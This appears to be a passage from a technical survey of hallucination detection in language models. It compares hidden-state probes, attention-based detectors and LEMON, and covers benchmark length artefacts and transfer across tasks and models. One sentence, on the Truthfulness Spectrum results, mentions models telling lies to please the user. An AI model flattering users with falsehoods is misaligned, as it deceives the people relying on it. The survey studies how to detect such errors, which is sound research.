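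A filtered version of HaluEval controls for answer length by keeping equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers at every length, which leaves 1,108 of 10,000 answers. On this filtered benchmark, the word classifier scored 0.663 and the hidden-state probes scored 0.79 to 0.85, so the probes use something beyond vocabulary. The seven attention statistics scored 0.63 to 0.66, no better than the word classifier.

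An artefact like this can change which method scores highest, as well as raising scores overall. A trained classifier benefits most, whether its inputs are hidden states or attention weights, because it learns whatever separates the labels. A score that needs no training benefits only if it happens to change with length in the right direction. The artefact also brings the best methods close to the maximum score, where a detector that has learned something about support and one that has mostly learned about length get similar results. The difference would appear only on new data without the artefact.

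This is a good reason to be careful with *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026), which reports some of the highest scores for plain probes. Aiersilan tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 400 items from each of four datasets. The models were quantised, meaning their weights were stored at lower precision, here four bits each, to fit on a cheap graphics card. On HaluEval-QA, probes scored 0.997 to 0.998, compared with 0.866 to 0.941 for the entropy of first-layer attention and 0.439 to 0.529 for EigenScore.

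The answers come from HaluEval-QA, so they have the same kind of length difference. If length alone can reach 0.970, a probe needs to learn very little else to reach 0.998. Aiersilan's comparison does not include a baseline that uses only length or wording. Length could also explain the attention result. Aiersilan attributes that result to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer, and the signal is much weaker on the other datasets. But HaluEval-QA differs from those datasets in having both passages and long wrong answers, so either could be responsible.

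There are two other reasons for the gap between the probes and EigenScore. The paper reports each probe's best layer out of 29 or more, apparently chosen by its score on the same 80 or so test items, which favours the probes slightly. More importantly, the probes see the supplied answer, but EigenScore samples new answers from the question alone. A question's right and wrong answers therefore get scores from the same distribution, so the AUROC must be near 0.5 however good the method is. Aiersilan also attributes the result to the protocol rather than the method.

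OpenHalDet gives a better idea of how hard the HaluEval-QA questions are, because each model writes its own answers. SAPLMA's AUROC there is 0.68 to 0.86, depending on the model. The supplied answers probably explain much of the drop from 0.998, though the models, layers and labels also differ. Li and colleagues don't test an answer-only classifier either, and length may well predict errors in their data too.

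### Stronger plain probes

The usual probe on raw hidden states is a weak baseline. It uses the hidden state of the last token or an average over all tokens, and both can miss a signal confined to one or two words. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) tests a probe that learns which tokens matter. It predicts the risk of a factual or contextual error before the model answers, so it uses only the hidden states of the prompt.

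The probe learns a query vector q with as many entries as a hidden state. For a prompt with hidden states h₁, h₂ and so on, it computes

weight of token j = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σ exp(q · hₖ)

and takes the weighted average of the hidden states. A logistic regression turns this average into a probability. If three tokens have dot products of 0, 0 and 3 with q, their weights are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, where a simple average would give each a third. This resembles what an attention head does, but it is separate from the language model's own heads and uses only hidden states, so it is still a plain probe.

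Miftakhova and Zaytsev also changed the training labels. The usual label records whether the model's most probable answer is right, even though the model might answer differently when it samples. They instead sample ten answers and use the share that are wrong. If the most probable answer is right but seven of the ten samples are wrong, the usual label is 0 and theirs is 0.7.

On three question-answering datasets and five models with up to 9 billion parameters, learned weights beat the simple linear probe by as much as 23.1 AUROC points. Adding the new labels then helped less, raising AUROC on SQuAD from 73.2 to 78.0 for Gemma-4-E2B but only from 85.2 to 85.7 for Qwen3.5-9B. The 23.1-point gap probably overstates the value of learned weights, because the linear probe used the last layer and Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that middle layers carry more of the signal.

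Even so, a gain of that size is larger than most reported leads of mechanism-based detectors over plain probes. For example, RAGLens beat SAPLMA by 13 points on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B, but some of that lead probably came from max pooling, since raw hidden states could do about as well as RAGLens's features after the same processing.

Results outside hallucination detection are similar. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features with ordinary probes on many classification tasks. They chose conditions where interpretable features ought to help, such as few labels, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. The sparse features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes didn't consistently improve results. Their experiments tested general concepts,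 not errors in a model's own answers, so RAGLens could still be an exception. Testing this would require comparing its features with a probe with learned token weights on the same answers, at the same layer, with the same number of labels.

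## Transfer to new tasks and new models

Detectors often have to score answers unlike the ones they were trained on. The answers may cover a new domain, as when Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on cities and other topics and tested it on companies. They may also come from a new task, such as summarization or arithmetic after training on trivia, or from a new model with different internals.

A plain probe handles each of these changes poorly. A probe trained on cities may have learned to detect obscure place names, which doesn't help with companies, even though the model is recalling facts in both cases. A new task also changes the length and format of the answers and the reasoning behind them. These differences affect the hidden state, and a probe trained on one task cannot have learned which of them to ignore.

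A new model is the hardest case, because the entries of a hidden state have no fixed meaning across models. Suppose two models have hidden states with two entries, and true answers sit at (0, 0) in both, but false answers sit at (2, 0) in the first and (0, 2) in the second. A probe that uses only the first entry separates true from false answers perfectly in the first model but can't tell them apart in the second. In a pilot study, *CHORD* (2026) trained three hidden-state detectors, including SAPLMA, separately on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, whose hidden states have the same length. Each detector did well on the model it was trained on and fell to near chance on the other two.

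### Probes on new tasks

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics, film-review sentiment and common-sense puzzles. The probes performed well because they used the hidden state at the tokens that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct, probing these tokens gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token.

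Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another mostly scored above 0.5. This is weak evidence of transfer, because a simple baseline that used only the model's output scores for the answer tokens did about as well. The few cases where probes beat the baseline were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about film roles.

The test favored the probes. Orgad and colleagues picked the layer and token that worked best for the target dataset, which requires labels from that dataset. They also counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, in case the signal reversed between datasets. Someone using the probe on a new task without labels wouldn't know whether the signal had reversed.

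Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found the same pattern on seven datasets. To explain it, they trained linear probes on different tasks and compared the directions that the probes' weights form in the hidden states. The cosine was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks and above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where probes trained on one worked well on the other. Across all pairs, the correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59. "Orthogonal" overstates the result, since a cosine of 0.4 would be a substantial overlap in a space with 3,584 dimensions. Their plots of the hidden states are more informative. The states cluster by task, and the difference between right and wrong answers is small by comparison.

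Layer choice also affects transfer, and a probe that scores well on its training task can still fail on a related one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on those facts from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was about 0, so they rated true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes on middle layers handled both affirmative and negated statements.

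Smaller changes do little harm. In *HACK* (2025), a probe on Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 5% when researchers changed the prompt setting but kept the TriviaQA dataset.

### Training on many datasets

Training a probe on many datasets may keep it from learning the peculiarities of one. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a probe for Llama-2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA alone. Its accuracy was 82% on TruthfulQA but 54%, barely above chance, on eight other datasets. They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight, which cover three other kinds: closed-book question answering, summarization and sentence completion.

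| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-2-13b-chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8 | 72.7 | 59.1 |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| Logistic regression | 69.2 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| Difference between averages | 70.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 |

The last row shows a simpler probe, whose direction is the difference between the average states for correct and incorrect answers. Variety in the data mattered much more than the number of examples, since ten per dataset did about as well as 800.

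Liu and colleagues take this as support for a single truth direction that holds across tasks. However, they took wrong answers from multiple-choice options, altered the facts in a text or had GPT models write convincing false answers, instead of using the probed models' own mistakes. A probe could learn signs of this construction that recur across datasets but may be absent from a model's own mistakes, so their conclusion calls for caution.

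The accuracies in the table are percentages averaged over the eight test datasets. A probe could also reach them without a single truth direction. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of their datasets and tested it on the seventh, it still did much worse than one trained on the seventh. But a probe trained on all seven came close to the task-specific ones, and so did a probe made by adding up the seven sets of weights. One probe can therefore combine several task-specific directions, because directions that overlap little barely interfere. A probe trained on 41 datasets may do well on a new task because the task resembles one of the 41. The results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) are consistent with either a single truth direction or several task-specific ones. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but missed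 lies told to please the user, while a probe trained on every kind did well on all of them.

The evidence for transfer is weaker for contextual hallucinations. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) attributes most of the best detector's performance on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation in the data. On out-of-distribution data, every method it analyses performs close to chance, and sparse-autoencoder features give no consistent benefit.

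### One model processing another's text

Some researchers report that probes transfer well between models, meaning that a probe attached to one model still works when that model processes text written by other models. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), the AUROC in this setting was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own text, across five models. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), detectors generally did best on their own model's answers, but the size of the model they were attached to mattered more than whether it had written the answer.

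This suggests that researchers can fit a probe for a new model by running old labelled answers through it, without labelling anything again. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that extracting the new hidden states takes under an hour per model on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. However, the probe learns from other models' mistakes, and in *HACK* such a probe was worse at detecting a model's own mistakes.

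### Head numbers don't match

Attention looked easier to transfer between models than hidden states, because a weight of 0.7 on "Riyadh" means the same thing in every model, while the meaning of a hidden state's 512th entry varies from model to model. Chuang and colleagues had also transferred their lookback detector from a 7B model to a 13B one, but only by fitting a regression between the two models' lookback ratios.

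Transfer between models is difficult because a detector also needs to know which head a weight came from. A layer adds up its heads' contributions, so renumbering the heads would leave the model's output unchanged, and separately trained models have no reason to number them alike. *LEMON*, by Guy Bar-Shalom and colleagues, shows this mismatch with a restaurant description. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both wrote that the restaurant opens every day through Sunday, although it closes on Mondays. At the word "Sunday", the two models' 1,024 lookback ratios, matched by layer and head number, had a correlation of 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30 had a ratio near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral. Over 104 hallucinated words that the models shared, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

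### How LEMON works

LEMON is a detector built so that head numbers can't matter. It works in five steps:

1. Turn the answer into a graph. Each node is a window of eight answer tokens, and one extra node stands for the whole prompt. Links carry the attention weights of every head, and the detector discards weights below 0.1.
2. Give each node its attention to itself, for every head, and the average probability of its tokens.
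3. Let each node add up the values of the earlier nodes it attends to, along with the weights on the links. A small network turns the total into a new value, and the same network serves every head in every layer.
4. Pass each head's sequence of values through a small transformer, which compares each window with earlier ones.
5. Average the results over all heads and layers, and turn the average into a score.

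Suppose two heads have values of 0.9 and 0.2. A logistic regression with weights of 2 and −1 gives 1.6, but −0.5 if the heads swap places. If LEMON's shared network squared its input, it would output 0.81 and 0.04, which average 0.425 in either order. This average can be computed for a model with any number of heads.

As a trade-off, LEMON can't learn that a particular head matters. Its design is based on how heads are arranged in models and doesn't include a hypothesis about what each head does when a model hallucinates.

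### Results on unseen models

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. They used the summaries, question answering and data-to-text tasks in RAGTruth. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, averaged over the three tasks.

| Unseen model | Token probabilities | Plain probe | Lookback ratios | Lookback ratios, aligned heads | LEMON |
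|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57.8 | 52.9 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52.3 | 52.5 | 53.9 | 54.2 | 75.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 57.5 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58.3 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.6 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 50.1 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1 | 52.2 | 50.0 | 58.7 | 66.3 |
| Average | 59.8 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 57.1 | 69.4 |

The aligned version pairs layers at similar depths, then pairs the heads within them whose average ratios are closest. This recovers some of the signal but still does worse than token probabilities, which need no training. The pairing is crude because two heads can have the same average for different reasons.

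The plain probe was unlikely to do well here, because the researchers only padded the hidden states to equal length and did not map one model's states onto another's. The token-probability baseline is also weak, because it is untrained. A small transformer trained on the token probabilities alone scored 64.5, so attention accounts for about five of LEMON's ten points over the untrained baseline.

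People labelled the answers of the two Llama models and Mistral-7B, while Qwen2.5-32B labelled the other three models' answers and tended to flag supported statements as hallucinations. LEMON averages 73 on the first group and 66 on the second, so noisy labels may be lowering its scores on the second group.

LEMON did nearly as well when trained on one model and tested on the other five, averaging 66.9. It had trained only on answers with a supplied text, but it averaged 67.7 on ten further models answering questions from memory, compared with 53.8 for token probabilities. These test sets are small, at 53 to 100 answers each.

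The advantage depends on having no labels for the new model. With ten labelled examples, an adapted version of LEMON beat a lookback detector trained on the same ten by 2.2 points. With more examples, the two were about level.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured LEMON's overhead on a single example with Llama-2-13B. LEMON added 6% to the time per token, and a more complex variant added 8%. The detector itself took 0.3 of the 2.6 extra milliseconds, and extracting attention weights and updating the graph took the rest.

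### Transfer figures for the other detectors

The table gives AUROC as a percentage before and after each change. The first five rows come from the HaluBench test on Qwen3-8B and can be compared with one another. HalluSAE, SAPLMA and HaloScope also share a test.

| Detector | Fitted part | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | None | New sources | 66 | 66 |
| INTRYGUE | Number of heads | New sources | 66 | 65 |
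| *LLM-Check* attention score | One setting | New sources | 62 | 57 |
| TOHA | Choice of heads | New sources | 61 | 55 |
| *Lookback Lens*, simplified | Choice of heads | New sources | 66 | 51 |
| AggTruth, all heads | Weight for each head | Summaries to questions | 71 | 66–72 |
| CodeTD | Decision trees | New code benchmark | 82 | 69 |
| HalluSAE | 100 features and their weights | HaluEval to TriviaQA | 93 | 80 |
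| SAPLMA | Network on hidden states | HaluEval to TriviaQA | 79 | 64 |
| HaloScope | Probe on several layers | HaluEval to TriviaQA | 84 | 79 |
| H-Neurons, tested by Vaddi and Vaddi | Weights on a few neurons | Six kinds of task | 78 | 56 |
| *Lookback Lens* | Weight for each head, and a regression | 7B to 13B model | 93 | 81 |

Whether a detector has a mechanistic motivation doesn't predict how well it transfers. HalluSAE lost 13 points where HaloScope, a plain probe, lost 5. H-Neurons lost more than SAPLMA, though on a harsher test, and they transferred much better between sets of factual questions. *CrossHallu* (2026) tested transfer between English and Arabic and between domains in six models. Hidden states transferred best, and attention helped only in some cases.

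How much a detector fits to labels is a better guide to how well it transfers. RAUQ and INTRYGUE fit almost nothing to labels and their scores barely drop on transfer, though they start at only 66. AggTruth is the main exception, since it learns a weight for every head and still transferred well.

A mechanistic approach could help most with new models, because it can identify attention heads by what they do instead of where they are. INTRYGUE already does this for induction heads, and its method works on any open-weight model without labels. Bar-Shalom and colleagues didn't include INTRYGUE or RAUQ among their baselines, so it isn't clear that a trained detector like LEMON is the better choice for a model with no labelled answers.
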